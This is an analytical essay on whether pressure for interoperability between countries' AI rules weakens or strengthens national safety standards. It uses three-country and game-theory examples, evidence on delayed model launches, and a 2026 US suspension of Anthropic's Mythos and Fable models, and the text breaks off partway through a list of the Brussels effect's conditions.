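# Does pressure for interoperability push national AI safety rules toward the weakest standard?

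## What interoperability means for national AI rules, and how to tell whether a rule has weakened

Interoperability of rules is the degree to which a firm that meets one country's rules can operate under another country's without repeating the compliance work. Governments and technology companies often say that national rules on artificial intelligence (AI) should be interoperable with those of trading partners. This appeals to developers because one that sells the same model in thirty countries would rather meet one set of safety requirements than thirty. The worry is that countries that have to fit their rules together will all adopt the weakest country's standard. The opposite could also happen, with lax countries copying strict ones. A government that waits to see what its partners do may also end up passing no rule at all.

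The question matters most to countries that import their AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Companies in the United States and China build most of those models, so the twenty have to govern products whose makers they can neither license nor tax. They can still set conditions for selling or using a model on their territory. But if those conditions differ greatly from other countries' rules, the developer may decide that a mid-sized market is not worth the extra work.

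The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, divides the cost of differing rules into three parts in *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* A trader has to find out which rules apply, adapt the product to them, and prove to each authority that the product complies. Some kinds of interoperability remove all three costs and others remove only the cost of proof, which is one reason their effects on safety differ so much.

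### Compatible rules and compatible software

Interoperability also has an older, technical meaning in computing. The Montreal research centre CEIMIA, in its *Policy Brief* on AI interoperability, defines technical interoperability as the ability of AI systems and networks to function together. It defines regulatory interoperability as the consistency and overlap of rules across jurisdictions and sectors. Either can exist without the other. For example, two countries could require identical safety tests for chatbots that cannot exchange messages, and two AI agents that share a communication protocol may face contradictory laws. Here, the term refers only to the compatibility of rules.

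Even in that narrower sense, people use the word loosely. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), the longer report behind CEIMIA's brief, uses overlap, harmonization and interoperability as names for the same thing, the simplification of a crowded field. That works well enough for the report's aim of cutting compliance costs, but it makes it harder to tell whether rules get weaker, because a country can simplify compliance for a firm by adopting stricter rules, by dropping its own, or by keeping every rule and accepting a foreign laboratory's certificate. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, comes closer to this distinction. It says that interoperability does not require identical rules and should let systems operate across borders "without undermining safety or rights", though whether an arrangement achieves that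 aim depends on the form it takes.

### The forms interoperability can take

Harmonization means making the content of different countries' rules the same or more similar. The OECD lists four routes to a common rule: one country adopts another's, several countries write a rule in a joint institution, they agree on one without such an institution, or they all refer to the text of an outside rule-maker, usually an international organization. Australia and New Zealand, for instance, set common energy-efficiency requirements for household appliances. Countries can still enforce a common text differently. To adopt it, a country may have to give up a rule that suited its own conditions better.

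Mutual recognition means accepting a product or a test because another country has approved it, while each country keeps its own rules. It takes two forms, with very different consequences. A country may recognize its partner's *rules* and let firms sell anything they can lawfully sell in the partner country. The OECD finds this rare outside the European Union and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Most agreements instead recognize only the partner's *testing*. A laboratory abroad checks the product against the importing country's requirements, and the importing country accepts its certificate. *Trade Costs in Regulatory Co-operation* (2017), an OECD study of twelve cooperation schemes, uses "mutual recognition" only for testing, so a politician and a trade official can mean quite different things by the term.

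The OECD says agreements to recognize another country's tests work only where the underlying rules already differ little and the regulators trust each other. CEIMIA recommends such agreements for AI, so that an audit done in one country would count in another. That looks difficult for now under the OECD's conditions, because national AI rules still differ widely.

Equivalence means accepting compliance with another country's rule only after judging that the rule achieves as much as one's own. This judgement distinguishes equivalence from the recognition of rules. The European Union and the United States treat their organic food rules as equivalent, so a producer certified under either programme may sell under the organic label in both markets. In food and health regulation, equivalence protects the importer's standard well but does little to ease trade, because a favourable judgement is hard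 to obtain. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food and health measures, the exporting country must demonstrate that its rule reaches the importer's level of protection, and the importer may refuse until it does. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, count only thirty-six recognition decisions since 1995, and they attribute the low number more to this right of refusal than to the technical difficulty of the proof.

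Countries can also cite a shared technical standard, a voluntary document from a specialist body that gains legal force when a law refers to it. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organizations manage AI, instead of writing requirements from scratch. Trade law gives them a reason to do so. Under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a World Trade Organization treaty, a rule that serves a legitimate aim such as safety and follows the relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless a trading partner shows otherwise. A country whose rule is stricter than the standard loses this presumption and may have to defend the rule, while a country whose rule is weaker gives exporters little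 reason to object. However, the treaty covers goods, and it is doubtful how far it applies to AI that customers use as an online service.

The lightest form of interoperability is a shared reporting format, which firms use to describe what they do and which several governments accept or at least read. Inside Global Tech reported that the OECD launched a voluntary framework of this kind on 7 February 2025, for companies to report how they apply the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. A related device is the mapping document, which shows officials and firms where two frameworks overlap. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024) gives an example in which Singapore and the United States matched Singapore's AI Verify testing framework against the American risk-management framework. Neither the reporting format nor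 the mapping document changes what national law requires.

### Floors, ceilings and the reach of a rule

Countries that agree on a common level for their rules can make it a floor, which is a minimum they may exceed, or a ceiling, which is a maximum they may not. A floor can only raise the rules of the countries it binds and a ceiling can only lower them, but press releases tend to call either one a "common standard".

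Rules also differ in which firms they cover. A sale-based rule, such as a crash test for cars, applies to products sold in a country, wherever they were built. A location-based rule, such as a limit on factory smoke, applies only to firms that operate there. A firm that dislikes a location-based rule can threaten to move, but to resist a sale-based rule it has to threaten to withhold its product. The classic fear of a race to the bottom, in which countries lower their rules in turn to attract or keep business, developed around factories. The legal scholar Peter Swire describes it, for American environmental law, as states lowering their standards to suboptimal levels in an effort to attract industry. That mechanism does not necessarily apply to a country that wants to buy AI models and has no developer to lose.

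### An example with three countries

Suppose that country A requires no safety tests before a company may sell an AI model there, country B requires two, and country C requires five, including B's two. Firms run only the tests that each country requires. A firm that sells in all three countries therefore runs seven tests, two for B and five for C, and two of the seven are duplicates.

The three countries could also negotiate a common rule that needs everyone's consent. If A will not agree to any required tests, and B and C want an agreement badly enough to accept that, the common rule is zero tests, and buyers in B and C lose all their tests. The veto alone does not produce this outcome, because C can also refuse to sign, and then every country keeps its own rule. If A wants access to C's market more than it dislikes testing, the same procedure can produce a common rule of five tests.

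A floor of two requires A to add two tests and doesn't affect B or C. A ceiling of two leaves A at zero and B at two, but C has to drop three tests. Requiring exactly two tests everywhere is both a floor and a ceiling, so buyers in A gain two tests and buyers in C lose three. Whether people are safer overall then depends on how many live in each country and on what C's dropped tests would have caught.

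Mutual recognition of rules works differently, because no parliament has to do anything further. B and C promise to admit whatever A has approved, so firms get A's approval, which requires no tests, and sell in all three countries. Protection is then zero everywhere, but the laws still require zero, two and five tests, so comparing them before and after would show no change. If only B and C sign, firms certify in B, and C's effective standard falls from five tests to two.

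Recognition of testing has none of these effects. If a laboratory in A runs C's five tests and C accepts the certificate, the model sold in C has still passed all five. If B accepts the same certificate, the firm needs five tests instead of seven. The arrangement depends on the quality of the laboratory's testing, so C has to be able to check that work and to stop accepting the laboratory's certificates.

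Under equivalence, C asks whether B's two tests detect as much as its own five. If they do, C can accept them and lose nothing. If they do not, C refuses. A could never qualify because it has no tests. The danger is that other interests could bias C's judgement. For instance, C might declare two tests as good as five because it wants a trade agreement.

A shared technical standard can weaken a country's rule or leave it unchanged. If the standard only specifies how to carry out each test, each country still requires the same number of tests. If it contains three tests and C's law treats anyone who meets the standard as compliant, C's requirement falls from five tests to three, through a technical document that few legislators will read. A common reporting form doesn't change any legal requirement. The firm reports in one format that it ran no tests for A, two for B and five for C, though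 publicity might still shame it into testing more.

| Arrangement | Tests behind a model on sale in A | In B | In C | Does the written rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Common rule, with A refusing anything above zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, in B and C |
| Common rule at C's level | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes, in A and B |
| Floor of two | 2 | 2 | 5 | Yes, in A |
| Ceiling of two | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes, in C |
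| Mutual recognition of rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Mutual recognition of testing | 0 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Equivalence, honestly judged | 0 | 2 | 5, or B's 2 if they detect as much | No |
| Shared standard on how to run tests | 0 | 2 | 5 | No, or only in wording |
| Common reporting form | 0 | 2 | 5 | No |

The table assumes that the rules are sale-based. If C's five tests applied only to developers working in C, a developer could move to A and still sell its untested model to the public in C. Even if no developer moved, such a rule would protect hardly anyone in a country that imports nearly all its models. Mutual recognition of rules brings much of the same weakness into a sale-based system, because where a firm obtains approval starts to matter more than where it sells.

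### Measuring how demanding a rule is

The stringency of a real law, meaning how much it demands, has five dimensions: whom it covers, what it requires, whether it is binding, how the authorities enforce it, and when it takes effect. It therefore can't be measured by the number of tests alone.

Laws that look alike can differ widely in which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Schwab and colleagues point out that South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 and also requires a model to meet two other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the European presumption, which its provider may try to rebut, but is below the Korean threshold and so isn't covered there.

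The second dimension is what a rule requires. A duty can be worded so loosely that it requires almost nothing. For example, a law may order a yearly audit without specifying what the auditor must examine. Schwab and colleagues did not count such clauses as evaluation duties.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions in their survey, or 22 percent, are legally binding, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force. Some evidence from other fields suggests that binding force matters. When the OECD asked governments about agreements on goods such as wine, seeds and vehicles, governments reported in 52 percent of answers on best-endeavour outcomes that they had not implemented them, compared with 8 percent for binding outcomes. The OECD survey had only 87 usable answers to that question and relied on governments' reports about themselves. Legal form can also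 be a poor guide to how companies behave. Japan has no binding provision in the survey, yet a Japanese interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that companies there treat a ministry's guidance as an order, partly because it affects who wins public contracts.

Enforcement can weaken even when a rule's text doesn't change. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods study how individual American states enforce federal mining and air-pollution law, because a state can be lenient in enforcing a law it can't rewrite. Bodies set up specifically for AI often have no enforcement powers at all. Of the 31 that Schwab and colleagues found, only four do, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill.

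A delayed start date can weaken a rule and is easy to overlook. If a legislature postpones a duty by two years, no one has to comply with it during that time, even if its wording stays the same. The European Union has already revised the schedule for several of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems.

These dimensions can move in opposite directions. If C dropped one of its five tests but doubled the number of models it covers, there would be no single answer to whether its law had weakened, and a combined index would hide the trade-off. Reporting each dimension separately is better. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It assesses legal force separately from clarity, resources and implementation, and ties each score to the provision that supports it. The scores describe what a country's policies provide on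 paper, not whether enforcement succeeds or what the policies achieve.

### When less work costs no safety

A rule can demand less of firms without protecting people less, as defenders of interoperability rightly stress. Countries that belong to the OECD's system for sharing chemical safety data accept one another's test results, so firms do less testing. The OECD puts the saving at more than 309 million euros a year. The public also benefits, because the participating authorities can, according to the OECD, evaluate more chemicals together than they could alone. OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation and Trade* makes the general claim that governments can avoid *some* of the trade costs of differing rules without compromising the quality of protection. The drop from seven tests to five in the three-country example is a reduction of this kind.

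It is less certain how far the chemical case applies to AI. Chemists agree on how to run a toxicity test, and the OECD itself names shared methods as a condition for cooperation to work well. Evaluators of frontier models have no methods as settled as these. While methods are immature, a second test by a different laboratory may catch what the first one missed, even if it looks like duplication. When a country gives up a requirement, it is therefore useful to ask which failure that requirement would have caught that the remaining ones would not. If nobody can name one, the country has probably only reduced paperwork. Likewise, adding a sixth test that detects nothing new would make C's law more stringent without making anyone safer.

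### Weaker than what?

Whether interoperability has weakened a rule depends on what the country would otherwise have enacted. Comparing the law with its predecessor often gives the wrong answer. Suppose B had planned to raise its two tests to four, but settled on three after its trading partners objected. The law is stricter than before, but the pressure weakened it by one test. Or suppose a new government in C meant to cut five tests to two, but an international minimum stopped it at four. C's law is laxer than before, but interoperability made it stricter than it would have been.

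Researchers can't directly observe the rule a country would have adopted without pressure for interoperability, so they have to infer it from earlier drafts, consultation papers and ministers' commitments, or from a similar country that did not face the same pressure. All of these can mislead. An opening draft is often a bargaining position, and bills in every parliament lose clauses for reasons unrelated to trade.

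Weakening is hardest to detect in cases of regulatory chill, where a government postpones a rule or never makes it for fear of losing trade, investment or access to products. The idea comes from debates over environmental policy. *Do countries fail to raise environmental standards?* (Neumayer, 2001) examined the concern that governments leave their standards where they are because capital might flee. Unlike a race to the bottom, chill doesn't require any country to lower its standards, so there is no weakened rule to compare with an earlier one. Researchers can still study the draft of a bill that died in parliament, as Canada's AI bill did, but they have no text to study if officials never wrote the bill.

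An inventory of missing rules helps only a little in identifying regulatory chill, because it doesn't explain why the rules are missing. Schwab and colleagues recorded 205 cases in which a full search found no provision on a given subject, but governments may have had reasons other than fear for leaving those provisions out. For example, India's guidelines for a national database of AI incidents deliberately attach no penalty to reports so that companies will come forward, but on a checklist the missing penalty would look like timidity. A convincing case of chill needs evidence that the government had meant to act, that it then held back, and that officials at the time gave trade, investment or access to products as the reason.

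### Other causes, and what each hypothesis predicts

AI rules also change for reasons unrelated to interoperability. An election may bring in a party that dislikes regulation. A government may believe that light rules help domestic firms grow, and would believe it even if it had no trading partners. Companies may successfully lobby their own government. A larger country may threaten tariffs unless a law is repealed, but that is coercion, and it would work just as well if the two countries' rules were already fully compatible.

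*Revesz Critique*, a paper on American environmental law, distinguishes the race-to-the-bottom argument from the argument that state politics gives too little weight to the benefits of environmental protection. It notes that the political argument would hold even if industry could not move at all. A similar test can be applied to AI rules. If a government would have dropped its rule even with no foreign market to match and no product at risk of being withheld, then interoperability did not cause the change, even if officials said it did. In practice, the causes mix. A company that opposes a law for other reasons may well argue that the law is not interoperable, because that sounds better than asking for less regulation. A mention of interoperability in a speech is therefore weak evidence that it caused the change. Stronger evidence comes from timing, documents from before the decision, and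 the behaviour of countries that faced one kind of pressure without the other.

If interoperability weakens rules, strict countries should cut requirements after a laxer partner sets its own, the cuts should fall where the two countries' rules differed, and strict countries should not raise requirements to a similar degree when a partner becomes stricter. If it strengthens rules, lax countries should adopt duties from a stricter market that they had not planned to impose themselves. If it has a chilling effect, governments should announce bills, postpone them while a partner decides what to do, and resume work on them once it has decided. If other causes explain the changes, rules should follow elections and domestic politics, and countries under little pressure to match others should change their rules about as often as countries under heavy pressure.

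Whether a country tightens or loosens its rules may also depend on the reference point, the foreign law or international text it is told to match. The OECD observes that regulators cooperate more easily when one economy is much larger than the other, so that one makes the rules and the other takes them. Most AI importers are rule-takers. If the reference point determines the direction, the same small country would tighten its rules to match a strict partner and loosen or delay them to match a lax one, and officials would call both results interoperability.

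## The argument that interoperability weakens national rules

The argument that interoperability lowers safety standards starts from companies' costs and has five premises:

1. Differing rules cost firms enough to change where they launch products or invest.
2. A smaller country cannot make firms accept a rule of its own.
3. Its government therefore tries to match a larger partner.
4. Where its partners differ, it matches the less demanding one.
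5. A text that every country must accept goes no further than the least willing country allows.

Premises 1 to 4 build on one another, so that part of the argument fails if any of them is false. Premise 5 is about negotiated texts, and negotiation could produce a weak rule even if no company had ever threatened to leave a market.

### What differing rules cost firms

The most ambitious estimate concerns data rules, not AI rules. The OECD and World Trade Organization's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) combined a business questionnaire with a model of the world economy. It estimated that world GDP would fall by more than 1 percent if data-flow rules split along geopolitical lines, and by 4.5 percent if every country fully restricted its data flows. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the study did not try to put a precise figure on the effect of today's rules. It also estimated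 that world GDP would fall by nearly 1 percent if every country abolished its data-flow rules, because people would trust trade less even though it would become cheaper. If every country combined open data flows with safeguards, GDP would rise by 1.77 percent. So even if divergent rules are costly, weakening them may not be the best economic remedy.

Estimates for AI are narrower. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one that puts the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act at up to 17 percent of the total expense of an AI system, and another that puts it at up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both cover a single law, and a developer would still pay these costs if every other country had copied the Act word for word. They don't measure the cost of divergence, which comes only from the extra work that a second, different law requires.

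Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, comes closer to measuring the burden of differing rules in Canada, where an organization may face federal rules and those of several provinces. Organizations reported that separate assessments for each jurisdiction take 12 to 16 weeks and produce three to five unconnected sets of documents. Etemad's company developed a framework for merging these assessments, so it benefits if the burden looks large. The App Association, an industry lobby, has a similar interest. In its survey, nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and the UK reported launch delays, and more than a third said they had removed or downgraded features to comply. These figures measure the burden of regulation as a whole, not just the part caused by differences between rules.

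National AI rules do diverge. Fritz and Giardini, who run a database of digital policy, compared eleven AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and found differences even between governments with the same aim. China and the EU both legislate against discrimination, but China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content, while the EU bans social scoring and tells providers of high-risk systems to guard against biased training data. Fritz and Giardini argue that such differences hurt small firms most and lead some companies to leave markets entirely. The gap may be smaller for frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on the broad outline of frontier regulation, with disagreement about definitions and whom the rules should cover.

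A company deciding whether to enter a country compares the profit it expects there with the cost of the extra work that only this country requires. If that work costs $2 million, a developer that expects to earn $50 million in the country will enter, and one that expects $1 million will stay away. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for small firms and small markets, but much less plausible for a leading developer in a large market. None of the figures above isolates what divergence costs such a developer.

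### AI products withheld or delayed because of local rules

The best record of what companies actually do is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research institute GovAI. It compares EU and UK launch dates with US ones for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26 percent of its releases in the EU.

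This supports premise 2 in part, since companies sometimes refuse a market's terms, even those of a market as large as the EU. But the rules they refused were mostly about data protection, especially the use of personal data in training. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, although the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable. Most people could use the best models on time. The leading model on a widely used capability ranking was never delayed in Britain and was delayed only once in the EU, where the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. European programmers could already use that model through its developer interface. Delays became rarer over the years, and GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had held back from either market in the first five months of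 2026.

Britain waited less time for access than the EU despite its smaller market, so market size does not explain the difference. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, and GovAI attributes the EU's longer wait to more aggressive enforcement and to European regulators' slowness in clarifying how the law applies to language models. A government could conclude that lenient enforcement brings products sooner. It could also conclude that it should tell companies early what the law requires, which need not make anyone less safe.

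The most prominent recent case involves Apple. Its *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that European iPhones and iPads would not get the company's new assistant that year, though European Macs would. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that would have required it to give rival assistants deep access to its devices. Apple wanted to phase in that access over 18 months, but it said the European Commission refused this and every other proposal. The dispute was about software interoperability and did not involve any AI safety rule.

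It is also hard to know how far to believe a company's explanation. When Apple delayed an earlier set of AI features in 2024, it cited "regulatory uncertainties" under the same law, DW reported. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) asked at the time whether several technology companies had more strategic reasons for their postponements. A company arguing with a regulator may well benefit from having disappointed customers on its side.

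Counting delays also misses regulatory chill, because a rule that a government never made can't delay a product. Recent delays could be few because companies accept local rules, or because governments have stopped writing rules that companies would refuse. GovAI's dataset also leaves out countries smaller than Britain, and premise 2 should hold most strongly in those countries.

### The dispute over Mythos and Fable

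In 2026, users around the world suddenly lost access to two frontier models, Mythos and Fable, made by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. The company had announced Mythos in April but offered it only to vetted organizations because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic later released Fable for general use, with the same underlying capabilities and more safeguards.

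The US government objected to wider access to Anthropic's Mythos even before it issued any order. Anthropic's plan would have brought the number of organizations with access to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

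On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It considered the method narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak.

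Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as a condition, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the controls. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

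The receiving countries' rules had no visible effect on the shutdown. The order applied to foreigners based on their nationality, regardless of what their countries required of AI developers, and Anthropic's American customers also lost access to the models. Britain, which had no general AI law, lost access to Fable on the same day as the EU.

Europe's earlier difficulty in getting Mythos is a little less clear, because the talks were private, but European officials saw the AI Act as a way to obtain the model. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson saying in May that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* pointed out that lawyers were unsure whether the Act applied to Mythos while Anthropic was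 not offering it in the EU. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that by June the company had offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two were discussing how to keep it secure. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA had begun testing Mythos 5 but did not have the newer version 5.1. An insider said that the British government's AI institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, did not have 5.1 either.

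The episode shows how dependent importing countries are on foreign models. It is poor evidence that strict rules drive models away, because no importing country could have kept Fable in June by relaxing its AI law.

### Following a larger partner

A government that relies on foreign models has a reason to prefer rules that the models' developers already meet. John Lidiard, who co-wrote GovAI's study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider delays to model access when they design AI rules. Companies that testified in Ottawa on Canada's AI bill asked for compatibility with foreign rules, and British ministers reportedly feared that the country would lose access to models if it passed a strict law. Copying a partner's law also saves a small ministry much of the drafting.

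*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), published in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, describes a trade-off between two risks, regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. Regulatory arbitrage occurs when companies exploit differences between countries' rules, for instance by moving to wherever the rules are mildest. Fragmentation occurs when incompatible rules break up the market. Some companies also try to capture the regulatory framework, meaning that they try to get it written to suit themselves. Lancieri draws on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing, and expects the trade-off to push countries with similar interests to form clubs that harmonize their rules. But Lancieri also expects resistance, because interests differ and the stakes are high, and thinks countries may turn towards isolation instead.

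Some governments have reacted to dependence by trying to reduce it. Faveri and colleagues use the term "strategic fragmentation" for the current pattern, in which governments keep their own rules to serve national goals even when this reduces interoperability. After the June shutdown, some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and called for AI that Europe controls. In *Canada's AI Playbook*, David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, said the country does not want to rely on the large American cloud companies. The Canadian government plans to build its own computing capacity, legislate against specific harms and join coalitions on single issues.

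This alternative is expensive. Meta alone committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government committed C$2 billion to computing. Most importers will keep buying foreign models for years, so premise 3 probably describes a real pressure. That doesn't mean governments always yield to it, or that the partner whose rules they copy will be lax.

### Why a government might copy the less demanding partner

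Wanting interoperability does not by itself give a country a reason to copy the laxer of two partners. If Canada copied the European AI Act, a developer that already sells in Europe would have little new to do. Copying the stricter partner is costly only for firms that don't sell there. Proponents of the argument usually point to competition for business to explain why standards would fall.

*From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (Smuha, 2021) examines whether competition between governments would be good or bad for AI rules. The theory of regulatory competition goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns that attract residents with different local policies. It predicts that governments will experiment and discover the best rules if five conditions hold. Governments must be free to set their own rules and able to change them quickly, information about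 how well each regime works must be freely available, firms must be able to switch jurisdictions cheaply, and one country's rules must not have large side effects on others.

Smuha found that AI met the first condition, since no international body could bind states, but met the second only in theory, because understanding several countries' regimes takes a team of specialized lawyers. The condition on side effects looks like the hardest for frontier models to meet. A model that a company releases under one country's lax rules can help a criminal attack a hospital in another. The country with lax rules gains the business but bears only part of the damage, so it has a reason to regulate too little.

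A simple game shows how this can lead two countries to choose lax rules even though both would do better with strict ones. Each country chooses a strict or a lax rule for AI developers that work on its territory. If both are strict, each gets a payoff of 3. If both are lax, each gets 1. If only one is lax, developers move there, and it gets 4 while the other gets 0.

If Y is strict, X gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If Y is lax, X gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. X therefore does better by being lax whatever Y does, and the same is true for Y. Both end up lax and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stay strict does not help unless someone can enforce it, because each country gains by breaking it.

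Each of these payoffs can be split into two parts. The first comes from the country's own rule, which gives it 3 points if strict and 1 if lax. The second comes from business that moves, which adds 3 points to the country that gains it and takes 3 from the country that loses it. If only one of the two countries is lax, it gets 1 + 3 = 4 and the strict one gets 3 − 3 = 0.

If the rule is instead sale-based, covering every model on sale in a country, a developer gains nothing by relocating, and the 3 points no longer move from the strict country to the lax one. If only one country is lax, it gets 1 point and the strict country gets 3. Each country now gets 2 points more by being strict, whatever the other does, so both choose to be strict.

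| X's rule | Y's rule | Rule applies to developers working there | Rule applies to models on sale there | Models on sale, but developers skip a lone strict country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Strict | Lax | 0, 4 | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Lax | Strict | 4, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Lax | Lax | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

(X's payoff comes first in each pair.)

The last column adds the threat that matters most to an importer, which is that developers will skip its market. Suppose developers would skip a country if it alone were strict, reducing that country's payoff by 3 points, but would comply if both were strict, because losing both markets would cost them too much. X then does best by copying Y. If Y is strict, X gets 3 by being strict and 1 by being lax. If Y is lax, X gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. The countries could both end up strict or both end up lax,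 depending on what each expects the other to do. An agreement to be strict would hold because neither country gains by breaking it.

The likelihood of a race to the bottom therefore depends on the kind of rule and on how much the business that could move is worth. Even when rules apply only to local developers, a race starts only if attracting that business is worth more than the 2 points that separate a strict rule from a lax one. If it were worth 1 point, a lone lax country would get 2 points, less than the 3 it had before, so neither country would weaken its rule first. These payoffs are invented, but researchers have run statistical tests of the same mechanism on environmental and labour rules.

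Writers on AI do not always say which of these games they have in mind. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University article, compares AI developers to merchants who docked further along the coast to avoid a king's tax, and warns of a race to the bottom. That comparison fits location-based rules but not sale-based ones. The article proposes interoperability as the solution, with countries recognizing one another's core safety standards, but this works only if those standards are strong.

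A country may also have reason to copy the strict partner. Smuha notes that customers may refuse to buy AI they don't trust, so good rules could bring a country business. In the game, this would reduce the gain from being lax. GovAI's comparison supports the opposite view, since milder enforcement in Britain went with fewer delays. But the difference was four percentage points, mostly over data protection, which seems a small reward for a government thinking of dropping a safety rule. Premise 4 is the least convincing part of the argument for countries that mainly buy AI, but it is stronger for a country that hosts developers or hopes to attract them.

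### When everyone has to agree

Premise 5 depends on whether every country has to agree. Suppose five countries would accept a common rule requiring at most 0, 2, 3, 5 and 6 safety tests, respectively. If all five have to sign, the rule can't require any tests. If the country that refuses all testing stays out, the other four can agree on two tests. The three most willing countries can agree on three, and the two most willing on five. Each time the least willing country drops out, the rest can agree on a stricter rule, but it protects fewer people. Clubs of the kind Lancieri expects would therefore weaken the premise, though a club whose members share an interest in light regulation could also agree on a weak rule.

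A weak common text does not have to limit national law either. Fritz and Giardini note that 47 governments have endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which are general statements about matters such as fairness, transparency and safety. They counted 70 different requirements implementing those principles in the eleven rulebooks. The principles did not stop governments from legislating in detail, but a common text could still do so if it barred stricter national rules, or if companies persuaded a minister that signing it was enough.

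## The argument that interoperability strengthens national rules

People who think interoperability raises standards and people who think it lowers them both expect smaller countries to match a larger partner. They disagree only about whether that partner will be the stricter or the less demanding one. A firm that already meets a strict rule in a market too valuable to leave has little more to do if other countries adopt the same rule, so copying the strict partner can be the cheapest way for those countries to become interoperable.

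### Car emissions and the California effect

The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after California's rules on car exhaust. The state suffered badly from smog, and in the 1960s it set the first US limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars' tailpipes. It later added limits on nitrogen oxides. The rules applied to every new car sold in the state, wherever it was made.

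Carmakers complied because California buys more than a tenth of the new cars sold in the country, but for years they built one version for California and another for the other forty-nine states. The strict rule spread mainly through legislatures. Congress had allowed only California to set stricter limits than the federal ones, but in 1977 it let other states adopt California's limits, and in 1990 it tightened the federal limits to roughly California's level. California then tightened its rules again, and several north-eastern states moved to copy them.

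By then carmakers had already paid to develop the equipment, so complying in each additional state cost less, and legislators elsewhere could see that the cars worked. Some manufacturers stood to gain from stricter rules. German makers of large cars were fitting catalytic converters for the American market in the 1980s. Stricter European limits would cost them less than they would cost French and Italian makers of small cars, and the German government pressed for those limits.

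Federal law also steered states toward stricter standards. A state could keep the federal standard or copy California's exactly, but it could not write a third. This limited the number of standards to two while still letting states become stricter. If Congress had allowed only the federal standard, the same desire for uniformity would have kept California from setting a stricter one.

### The Brussels effect and its five conditions

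Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, developed a similar argument about the European Union. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford describes how EU rules spread through the pull of the European market, without any treaty, when five conditions hold:

1. The EU is a large enough market that firms will not give it up.
2. It has the capacity to write and enforce detailed rules.
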